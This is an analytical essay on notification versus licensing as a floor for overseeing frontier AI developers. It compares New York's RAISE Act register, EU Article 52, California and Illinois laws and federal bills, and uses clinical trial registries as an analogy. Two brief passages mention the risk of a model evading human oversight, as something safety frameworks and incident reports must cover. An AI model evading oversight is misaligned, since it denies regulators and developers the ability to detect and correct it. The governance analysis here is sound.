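# Notification without approval as a floor for oversight of AI developers

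## What does it mean to require notice but not permission?

A notification regime requires a firm or person to declare itself, a product or an activity to a public authority, but not to get permission before going ahead. The filing is called a declaration, and the authority compiles declarations into a register, which may be public or confidential. Under a licensing regime, the activity is unlawful until an authority approves it. Most countries use both. In Germany, for example, a company can open a broadband network once it has notified the regulator, but it must wait for approval before selling a new medicine.

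Lawmakers have recently begun to require notice from developers of the largest AI models. The European Union already requires it for models trained with the most computing power, and New York will require large developers to file declarations from January 2027. Supporters see such a duty as a floor, a minimum that is worth having even if nothing follows it and that can support any stricter rules that come later. Whether they are right depends first on what an authority can do once it has been notified.

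### From disclosure to licence

Notification is one of several controls that a government can place on an activity before it starts. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Control | What the firm does first | Who can stop the activity, and when | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Publishes what it likes, or nothing | Nobody, on account of the disclosure | The authority must show a breach of some other law |
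| Registration | Files a declaration and starts | The authority, after the start, if the firm failed to file or broke another law | The authority must show the breach; the firm need not justify the activity |
| Notice with a waiting period | Files, then waits a fixed time | The authority, before the start, if it objects in time | The authority must find grounds to object |
| General permit | Checks that its activity fits a category approved in advance, and often gives notice | The authority, at any time, by withdrawing the permission | The authority must justify the category at the outset and show good cause to withdraw |
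| Licence | Applies and waits for a decision | The authority, before the start, by refusing or by not deciding | The firm must show that it meets the standard |

Notice and permission requirements differ in what happens if the authority does nothing. Under registration, a waiting period or a general permit, the activity goes ahead, whereas under a licensing regime it cannot start until the authority grants a licence. If the regulator is understaffed, licence applicants therefore face delays, while under a notification regime the public bears the risk that activities may go ahead without review.

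The order ranks these rules by legal force, not by how long they delay a firm. A firm subject to a waiting period may well start later than one that files under a general permit and begins the same day. But a general permit rests on a prohibition that the authority has chosen to lift, so the authority can attach conditions to the permit and withdraw it. Names are a poor guide to legal force. A US pesticide "registration" is an approval, and the US Administrative Procedure Act lists registration among the forms of licence.

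### When is a light permit enough?

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2014), by two American law professors, contains the fullest theory of this middle ground. It responds to Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who some twenty years earlier had condemned regulatory permits as a "racket" for administrative abuse. Biber and Ruhl agree that the permit power is vast and open to abuse, but they think Epstein caricatured how permits work, and they propose general permits as a remedy for many of his concerns.

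In a shorter version under the same title, Biber and Ruhl (2016) define a permit as an agency's discretionary and reviewable permission to do something that a statute otherwise prohibits. A pure notification duty is not a permit on that definition, because there is no prohibition to lift. A notice-of-intent system is similar to a notification duty, but the agency first approves a whole category of activity. Anyone whose project fits the category then sends in a notice and proceeds, unless the agency moves to halt the work. Biber and Ruhl describe this end of the range as "permitted until prohibited", and a specific permit, which is a licence tailored to one applicant, as "prohibited until permitted".

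Biber and Ruhl base the choice between general and specific permits on the risk of harm and on how much instances of the activity differ from one another. When both are low, a general permit is enough, because examining each case closely would seldom change the decision. When both are high, the agency should examine each case. Mixed cases call for something intermediate. Biber and Ruhl allow exceptions, for example where a specific permit would shut out small firms or where political resistance would block any stronger rule, but they advise against relying on just one such reason, especially politics.

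Under the rule, the most capable AI models call for specific permits rather than notice, because the possible harms are large and two models that cost about the same to train can differ a good deal in what they can do. But a specific permit needs a standard for judging the applicant, and a general permit needs a prior finding that the category is acceptable. A government that does not yet understand the models can supply neither, though it can still require registration, which depends on neither. This seems a better argument for starting with notice than any belief that the risk is low, but it weakens as standards improve.

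Biber and Ruhl write that an agency that does not require notice has no idea who is engaged in the activity, and so cannot tell against whom to enforce the rules. Requiring notice only partly solves this problem. Critics of the US programme that regulates the filling of wetlands, which makes wide use of general permits, complained that the agency could not readily identify and prosecute violations. Members of the public are in a worse position than the agency, because they will not learn that a project is under way unless they regularly sift through the notices.

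The wetlands programme also shows how easily a notice requirement can become a permission requirement. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, drew on Biber and Ruhl's work for its 2015 recommendations on permits. It describes nationwide wetlands permits under which a developer may have to send detailed mitigation plans with its notice and then wait for the Army Corps of Engineers to authorise the work. These are formally general permits, but the developer still needs approval before starting. Moving towards approval can have legal consequences, because a court may treat each reviewed notice as a formal agency decision, with the procedures that such a decision requires. An authority therefore cannot count on being able to turn a notification regime into a licensing regime gradually.

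### European telecoms: notice as a ceiling

European telecoms law contains notification in nearly its purest form. The European Union's *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018) lets a member state require a notification from most new providers of networks and services, and nothing more. The state may not make the provider wait for an explicit decision. Once it has notified, the provider may start, although it still needs separate rights to use resources such as radio spectrum. The Code also limits the declaration to eight items:

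- the provider's name
- its legal status and registration number
- its address
- its website
- a contact person
- a short description of the network or service
- the member states concerned
- an estimated starting date

A regulator could not tell from any of this whether the network is secure. The authority can later shut out a provider for serious or repeated breaches, once milder measures have failed.

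The purpose was to open markets that states had reserved for a few firms. BEREC (2024), the body of European telecoms regulators, therefore describes notification as the most a state can require of a firm entering the market. States may require less: Denmark does not require notification, and France stopped requiring it in 2021. France now has no national register and tracks providers through its other dealings with them, such as allocating scarce resources. The system works at scale. In November 2024 the EU-wide database held entries for 45,983 services and 19,414 networks, though some national authorities updated it weekly and Austria's only once a year.

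A January 2026 proposal to replace the Code would keep a notification-based system, as the European Parliament's *Digital Networks Act* file records. According to Mondaq's *digital networks act proposal officially adopted*, a provider could start within a week once an authority had confirmed receipt of its notice. This departs slightly from pure notice, because the authority could delay the provider by confirming receipt slowly.

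### Why AI laws count computing power

Unlike a telecoms regulator, which can define a telecoms network in advance, an AI regulator has to decide which models it must be notified about before anyone knows what they can do. AI laws mostly decide this by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one multiplication. A cluster of chips performing 10^20 operations a second would take about twelve days to reach 10^26, the threshold in the New York and California laws. A general-purpose model above that threshold is a "frontier model". The EU's threshold is 10^25.

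The 10^26 threshold has no special scientific standing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found nothing in the machine-learning literature to suggest that models above it are particularly likely to be catastrophic. Most supporters of SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, defended the bill's use of the threshold as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading system. The threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the figure for a model before training begins, without testing anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a trigger based directly on dangerous behaviour would give developers a reason not to look for it.

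Training compute has become a less reliable proxy for a model's capabilities. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when it used more computing power on each answer, after training was over. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the training-compute threshold. It is also unclear which computing power to count, because a training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, and a developer may use a lot of computing power to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather attach duties to the company, for instance to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

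Catching a firm by mistake does less harm under a registration rule, where the firm only has to fill in a form, than under a licensing rule, where it has to stop. But failing to catch a model that should be covered is no less serious under registration, because the authority hears nothing about a model that falls below the threshold.

### The case for a floor

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) give the best-known statement of the claim that notification is the minimum oversight AI developers should face, in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They observed that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose, and that companies could only guess at what their rivals were doing. They argued that government should first find out which large models existed and who was responsible for them. Their proposed registry would cover models at least slightly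 more capable than GPT-4. Developers would file confidential descriptions of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model itself.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, restates the proposal and makes explicit that registration would not require a developer to meet any standard or run any particular test. She also departs from the usual rationale for the threshold, arguing that it should sit where the state can no longer see what developers are building, regardless of where the danger may begin. On that view, the weak link between compute and risk is less of a problem.

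The proposal includes enforcement powers that a telecoms notification lacks. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, and commercial buyers would have to check registration, which would make them gatekeepers, third parties that refuse to deal with an unregistered actor. A developer that filed a deceptive declaration could lose its registration. Hadfield goes further and describes suspension as an "off-switch" with which the state could quickly halt a model's deployment if it learned of a serious enough risk. The model could run until the authority prohibited it, which is Biber and Ruhl's "permitted until prohibited", but a developer with millions of customers would fear suspension much as a licence-holder fears revocation. Because the scheme adds these powers to notice, good results from it would not show that notice alone works.

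Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, also wanted regulators to have visibility, but as one of at least three building blocks, alongside safety standards and a way to enforce them. They worried that fines and other penalties, which follow a violation, would come late if a released model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They therefore considered requiring a licence before developers deploy such models widely, and possibly before they begin development, since thieves may steal a model before release and a developer may use it internally without releasing it.

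Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it could be excessive for the models of 2023 (a judgement that does not carry over to the models of 2026). They also warned that premature rules might ossify, and that regulators without enough expertise might fall under the industry's influence. Their paper lists Hadfield as a contributor, so the two groups were not rivals, although the listing does not imply that she endorsed every claim. Both groups would have begun with visibility, but Hadfield and colleagues thought disclosure and auditing might prove sufficient, while Anderljung and colleagues expected that the most dangerous systems might need more.

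Cuéllar also co-authored a more sceptical article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). It warns that the criteria for registration may not track risk, and that a register would have to cope with evasion, a large volume of filings and poor coordination between agencies. It also criticises licensing, which it says may entrench large incumbents. Stanford HAI's summary of the same research, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, adds that the agency and standards needed for licensing could take years to establish, and that many of the objections to licensing also apply to registration.

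Calling notice a "floor" involves two separate claims, and Hadfield and colleagues make both. The first is that notice is useful on its own. They argue that it would help officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls, and that registration would help distinguish scrupulous developers from those with something to hide. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because they expect most of the firms that comply to be harmless, and a registry would not identify developers who failed to register. An authority would need to find those developers some other way, through customers, chip suppliers or informants.

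The other claim is that notice makes later rules possible. A registry would give government a staff that understands the technology and a list of the firms a new rule would cover. Hadfield and colleagues call it a "foundational step" towards licensing where licensing proves necessary.

Notification could be useful in itself without helping to bring in stricter rules, or the reverse. A register might sit unread for years and still give a legislature the list it needs in a crisis. Or officials might use it every week, yet it could make a licensing requirement less likely because lawmakers can point to it as proof that they have acted. In European telecoms, most member states find notification worth keeping, even though the law forbids them to require more as a condition of entry. Evidence that notification is useful in itself would be an authority that learned something from declarations it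 would otherwise have missed, and acted on it. Showing that it leads to stricter rules would take a longer record, in which lawmakers later adopted a stricter rule that depended on the register.

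## What must AI developers declare today, and to whom?

New York's notification law requires each large developer to file a short statement about who it is, while the EU's requires a developer to send a notice for each model that meets the test. California and Illinois rely mainly on documents that developers publish, reports of serious incidents and, in Illinois, audits. No US federal law yet requires any of this.

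### New York: a register of companies

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the act's whole text. Section 1428 of the new text, also published separately as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), creates a register. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the office's costs.

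A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The count of operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which follow the main training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by shifting work to those stages. But it excludes the computing power that a finished model, such as o1, uses to produce each answer.

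The revenue test excludes a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, however large its models are. A company whose sales first pass $500 million during 2027 does not have to register until 2028. The act also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited New York universities doing academic research on AI.

The disclosure statement must contain four items:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
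- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
- its principal owners
- three contacts, the first of whom must handle inquiries from government

If a developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer, along with anyone who held such a stake in the past five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement lists only owners of 50% or more, so a company with no such owner would name nobody. For a private laboratory, the ownership list may be the only item in the statement that an official could not find on the company's website. The contacts could help an official reach someone quickly in an emergency.

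None of the four items identifies a model. Even the European telecoms declaration includes a short description of the network or service, but New York's statement has no equivalent. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if "the frontier model" changes ownership or the information in the statement changes materially. The reference to ownership is odd, because the statement lists no models. Training a new model does not clearly require a new filing, since it changes nothing the developer has reported.

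The office that runs the register could change this. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429 lets the office consider further reporting duties that would help safety and transparency, such as sending it a developer's safety framework, which the developer must otherwise only publish. Either provision might support a demand for a list of models. A developer could object that the legislature named only four items, but the wording is broad, and a list of models would be a modest addition.

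Section 1428 is worded as a prohibition, like a licensing rule, but the developer lifts the prohibition itself by filing a statement and paying. The section gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement and no procedure for deciding on one. The office could presumably return an incomplete statement, because it would not satisfy the section, but could not reject a complete one because it thought the company's safety work was poor. The section also does not let the office cancel a filing later, a power that Hadfield and colleagues proposed for deceptive declarations. The act's sanctions are financial penalties, which do not stop a model from running.

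Governor Hochul has shown some interest in going further, saying in September 2026 that New York could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

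The register belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The department will divide the full cost of administering the act, including indirect costs, among the large developers in "pro rata shares". The section does not specify how to calculate the shares, so the department might divide the cost equally or by revenue. Few companies are likely to meet both tests, so each may pay a noticeable part of the total.

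DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), published eight days later, named no company that had registered. From 1 January, when the rest of the act takes effect, the office must publish a list of developers that have filed, without their contact details. Until then, a company could register without the public learning of it.

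### How New York learns about models

New York requires information about individual models separately from the register. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report on its website by the day of release. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

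The act does not require developers to send these reports to DIGIT. Officials who want a list of the frontier models on the market will have to compile one by watching developers' websites. That is practical while the developers are few and well known. It works less well for a company the office has not heard of, which is where a register would help most.

A large developer must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts. They are confidential, and the act exempts them from the state's freedom of information law. This is probably the most valuable routine information the office will receive, because it concerns systems that no outsider can test. But the developer chooses how to assess the risk, and the office receives only a summary.

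The duties also cover different sets of companies. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish transparency reports and tell DIGIT about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large frontier developers must register or send summaries about internal use. A company with a very large model and little revenue could therefore be missing from the register when it first reports an incident.

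### The European Union: a notice for each model

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of each general-purpose model that has high-impact capabilities. A "provider" here is the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the text as amended in July 2026.

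The provider must notify without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger matters more for a large model. A cluster performing 10^20 operations a second passes 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, so a company that has booked such a cluster for several weeks knows beforehand that it will cross the threshold, and the notice can fall due before training starts. Article 52 requires this registration but does not make the provider wait for a reply.

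The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Article 52 does not require the provider to describe the training data or report the results of any safety test. If a provider relies on the compute threshold, an estimate of the number of operations might be enough. The Commission would then know that a very large model exists and who is responsible for it, whereas New York's register would not link a model to whoever is responsible for it.

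A provider whose model meets the condition may still argue that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. It must make this argument in the same notification and support it with enough evidence. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model is classified as having systemic risk. The provider therefore has to prove its case, as a licence applicant would, but the dispute is about the model's classification. Losing does not keep the model off the market, but the provider must then carry out the Act's further duties for such models, which include assessing and reducing their risks.

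In the EU, the notice opens a procedure that settles a model's legal status. A New York filing does little more than confirm that a large developer is covered, because the developer owes the same safety duties whether or not it registers. Providers in the EU therefore have a stronger incentive to contest a model's status, and the evidence they submit is more valuable because a company that wants an exemption has to explain what its model cannot do.

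If the Commission learns of a model that presents systemic risks and has received no notice of it, it may designate the model itself. It may also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts, using criteria in an annex to the Act. These criteria let it designate models below the compute threshold, which New York cannot do. A provider must wait at least six months after the designation to ask for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

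Designation partly answers the objection that training compute is a poor proxy for capability. If a small model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can designate it without waiting for the legislature to lower the compute threshold. But the Commission has to find out about the model first, most likely from the panel's alerts or the provider's own publicity.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The article sets no date for the first list. The Commission's page on the article links to guidelines on which models the rules cover but not to a list, so it is unclear whether one exists. A published list would cover only models that the Commission treats as posing systemic risk, so it would omit any model whose provider had notified the Commission but successfully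 argued for an exemption.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, whether or not the provider filed on time. Article 52 gives the Commission no power to halt a model.

### California and Illinois: publication and audit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the model for the rewritten RAISE Act. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, both laws have the same core duties, which are to publish frameworks for managing the risks of a developer's models and to report safety incidents to state officials. In California those reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 has no counterpart to section 1428, so a developer does not have to tell the state that the law applies to it.

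A published framework can contain far more than a registration form. New York, for instance, requires a large developer to describe in detail how it handles ten matters, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risk that a model might get around human oversight during internal use. The developer must publish the framework and follow it. After a material change, it must publish the new version within thirty days and justify the change.

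But publication leaves the developer to decide whether the law covers it. If a company believes its model used slightly less than 10^26 operations, it publishes nothing, and the state has no list of covered developers to check. Registration doesn't solve this problem, since the same company would not register either, but it does help with companies that accept they are covered. A developer that files in New York in effect concedes that it meets both tests, which should make it harder for the developer to deny later that the rest of the act applies.

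*Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), presents the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what to require. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government checks those disclosures. Ten months after SB 53 took effect, the report still listed which companies to cover among California's design choices, so coverage seems to be a practical question. A register would show the state which companies think they are covered, though it would not settle which ones should be.

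Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law also emphasizes published safety practices and incident reports, and the consultancy KPMG notes that it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit.

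According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text. California lawmakers added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version. Both states now require a developer only to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. Illinois's audit requirement is much stronger than registration because someone other than the developer checks whether its account is true. But the audit is a periodic check on a company that is already operating, and the developer does not need the auditor's approval for each release.

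Dunne thinks the three laws were apparently intended as a set, in which California supplies transparency, New York adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adds the audit. The laws overlap more than this suggests, since all three states require incident reports and published safety practices. Dunne expects many developers to comply everywhere with the strictest common standard, as many companies did with European privacy law. If he is right, Illinois's auditors will in practice be checking work that also matters to California and New York.

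The register is the part of New York's law that least resembles comparable laws. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by the AI developer Anthropic. Four measures recurred throughout: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Registration with an authority was not among them. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. His argument supports publishing safety practices and does not depend on a register.

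### Washington: voluntary access and pending bills

The US federal government learns about frontier models mainly through agreements. In June 2026 President Trump's administration set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to CSIS. The government learns much more from testing a model than it would from a form giving the developer's address. But companies can decline to take part, and the government does not learn this way about developers it has not thought to approach.

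On 25 June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a compulsory alternative, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Developers would have seven days from discovery to report, and the department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and committee chairs, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Another PYMNTS article, citing Reuters, says reportable incidents would include a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

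The bill would have the Commerce Department decide which models are covered, after consulting developers and other experts, instead of fixing a threshold in the statute. The department could then respond to changes in how companies build models, but it would need to know which models exist before it could designate them. The voluntary agreements could provide much of that information for the five companies that have signed them. For other developers, the department would need some form of registration or a general rule requiring them to identify themselves. In 2024 Commerce proposed compulsory reports on large training runs, but no such rule is in force.

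Under New York's law, DIGIT may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The seven-day deadline in Moran's bill probably fails that test because New York's is 72 hours, so developers would have to report under both laws. PolicySoup's legislative tracker entry, *H.R. 9477 (119th)* (2026), shows the bill with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and lists no cosponsors.

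A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July 2026. Sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, it would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that bill, too, as pending in committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its present term ends on 3 January 2027.

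The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to Dunne, the draft would have adopted the states' approach at the federal level and overridden other state law. A later Congress could revive that idea, and New York's register might then be short-lived. The administration is also opposing state AI laws through a December 2025 executive order, which created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

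### What each authority would learn about a new model

The table compares the New York register with the EU notice, the two other state laws and Moran's bill. It leaves out New York's separate duties to publish and report, which closely resemble California's.

| | New York, section 1428 | EU, Article 52 | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | House bill, H.R. 9477 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed; starts in 2027 | Referred to committee |
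| Trigger | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | A model has, or will have, high-impact capabilities | Having or releasing a frontier model; a serious incident | Similar to California; audits are annual | Discovery of a dangerous capability, breach or incident |
| Filer | Large frontier developer | Provider of the model | Frontier developer, with extra duties for large ones | Frontier developer; audits for large ones | Developer of a model that Commerce selects |
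| Content | Identity, addresses, owners, contacts | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Safety practices, incident reports, independent audit | Report of the incident or capability |
| Timing | Before the activity; renewal every two years | Within two weeks | Model report by release; incident deadlines vary with severity | Yearly for the audit | Within seven days |
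| Publicity | List of developers that have filed | List of models with systemic risk | Frameworks and model reports are public | Safety practices are public | Reports go to Commerce, and the gravest to Congress |
| Power to stop the activity | None | None in Article 52; Article 93 allows restriction or recall | None | No approval step | None; a reporting duty only |

Governments can have the power to stop AI developers even where these rules do not grant it, as most do not. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The government did not need a register to do this because officials already knew about both models, and Anthropic was among the companies that had agreed to federal testing.

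A register matters more when officials do not already know about a model, and in that case the New York and EU rules would work very differently. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue for 2026 registers in New York in December. The following March it starts training a new model, which it intends to sell in Europe, on a cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second. The model passes the EU threshold on the second day and New York's after about twelve days. The Commission should receive a notice by the middle of the month, and perhaps before training begins. New York's register stays the same, because the company's name, address, owners and contacts have not changed.

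In June the company's engineers start using the model for their own work. If the company assesses whether this use could be catastrophic, it sends DIGIT a confidential summary within about three months, unless DIGIT has agreed to a different schedule. The public learns of the model in September, when the company releases it and publishes a transparency report.

If the same company had earned only $100 million in 2026, it would not have to register in New York or send summaries about internal use. Unless an incident came first, DIGIT would learn of the model in September, on the same day as everyone else. If the company instead kept the model for its own use, it would have no release to report, and DIGIT might never learn of it.

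## What have clinical trial registries caught and missed?

The AI rules are too new to show whether notification works. Clinical trial registries have run for more than twenty years, and researchers have studied them closely, partly because anyone can read the declarations. The US National Library of Medicine has run the largest, ClinicalTrials.gov, since 2000. The sponsor of a trial, usually a drug company, university or hospital, fills in a form describing what it will test, on whom, and how it will judge success.

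### Hidden trials and shifting outcomes

Registration is a response to two problems, one of which is that sponsors do not publish every trial. If a company runs five trials of a drug and publishes only the two that went well, doctors will think the drug works better than it does, even if both papers are accurate. By 2005, newly revealed safety problems with the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller rofecoxib had made unpublished trials a public issue in the United States.

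The other problem can arise within a single published trial. A trial has a primary outcome, the main effect it is designed to detect, and usually a dozen or so secondary ones. By the usual statistical standard, a useless treatment will appear to make a difference on any one outcome about one time in twenty. Researchers who measure many outcomes can therefore often find something to report if they choose the primary one after seeing the data, a practice called outcome switching.

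Prospective registration, which means registering a trial before the first participant enrols, lets readers see when a trial's results never appear or when the paper reports a different primary outcome from the one registered. Late registration still reveals that the trial exists, but by then the sponsor may already know which outcomes look good.

Library staff reject registry entries with empty required fields, look for inconsistencies and confirm that an ethics board has approved the study, but they do not approve trials themselves. The ethics board decides whether a trial is safe and worth doing, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separately reviews new drugs and decides whether companies may sell them. Trial registration is therefore a notification regime that operates alongside licensing regimes. Its record is good evidence of how notice affects public knowledge, but little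 evidence of whether notice alone would protect anyone from a dangerous trial.

### The journal editors' rule

A 1997 US law already required sponsors to register trials that tested whether a drug worked against a serious or life-threatening condition, if they had filed an application with the FDA to study the drug. The law did not cover many other trials.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members' journals, which included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting from 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005, *Update on Trials Registration*). It covered surgery, devices and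 behavioural treatments as well as drugs, in any country. It exempted early trials that mainly tested toxicity or how the body processes a drug.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, compared the registry's contents on 20 May and 11 October 2005. The number of registered studies rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, and the number of organisations registering studies almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969. Universities, foundations and similar bodies had registered 273 trials of treatments by May and 4,825 by October.

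The comparison has no control group, but two details make it hard to attribute the increase to anything but the editors' rule. Registrations surged in the weeks around 13 September, and companies registered many trials that the 1997 law did not cover. Company trials without an FDA drug-study application rose from 77 to 1,348. The editors' rule also applied abroad, and by October more than half of the universities and other non-profit bodies using the registry were outside the United States.

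*Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 36,249 trials from about 140 countries by May 2007. The registry had nearly tripled in two years, before Congress imposed its own broader duty to register through the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act later that year. The act let the FDA penalise sponsors who failed to register a covered trial. It also required sponsors to post results on the registry within a year of a trial's completion, which the editors had not required.

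The editors could easily enforce their rule by declining a paper, whereas the FDA has to establish that the law covers a particular trial and that the sponsor broke it. The editors' rule also applied before a trial started, when the sponsor did not yet know whether the results would be worth publishing and so registered to keep the option open. Once disappointing results are in, the sponsor may not want to publish, in which case a threat to refuse the paper has no effect. These differences probably explain much of why registration succeeded so quickly while the requirement to post results has worked less well.

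Editors can also make exceptions. *Comparing different techniques of uterine artery occlusion during laparoscopic myomectomy* (2026) reports a trial that received ethics approval in October 2024 but was first submitted to ClinicalTrials.gov in December 2025. The authors acknowledge registering it retrospectively and write that they changed no outcomes after enrolment began. That may well be true, but a reader cannot confirm it from the registry.

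### "Investigational drug"

A sponsor could meet the 1997 law's requirement to name the treatment by typing "investigational drug". The law did not specify how informative the entry had to be, so the registry's staff had little power to insist on a real name. Zarin and colleagues examined the 2,026 drug and vaccine trials that companies had registered by May 2005 and found that 198 of them, or 10%, had a phrase like this instead of a name. Merck, GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Lilly had registered all 198. Merck had used such a phrase for 120 of its 132 trials.

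In May 2005 De Angelis and colleagues singled out "investigational drug" as meaningless and warned that they would treat a registration with uninformative fields as inadequate. By October Merck had corrected all but one of its vague entries, usually by adding the drug's name but sometimes by adding only a company serial number. The rate of vague entries across all companies fell to 2%. But GlaxoSmithKline had corrected only 6 of its 53 vague entries and Pfizer 4 of its 22, so the threat of refusal did not make every firm correct its entries promptly. The search also caught only obvious placeholders, so an entry such as "antibiotic" would have counted as specific.

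The entries for primary outcomes were worse. Companies could leave this field blank, and did so for 24% of the 2,670 treatment trials they registered between the two dates. Pfizer completed it for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. One member of the team graded 657 completed entries from the ten largest drug companies. The last column of the table shows what a researcher could change later without contradicting the entry.

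| Type of entry | Example from the registry | Share of entries | What could change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Clinical response | 17% | The measure and the time |
| Subject without a measure | Glucose regulation | 19% | The measure and the time |
| Measure without a time | Intravenous glucose-tolerance test | 23% | The time |
| Time without a measure | Tumour response at 3 months | 10% | The measure |
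| Measure and time | Change in glycosylated haemoglobin from baseline to 6 months | 31% | Neither |

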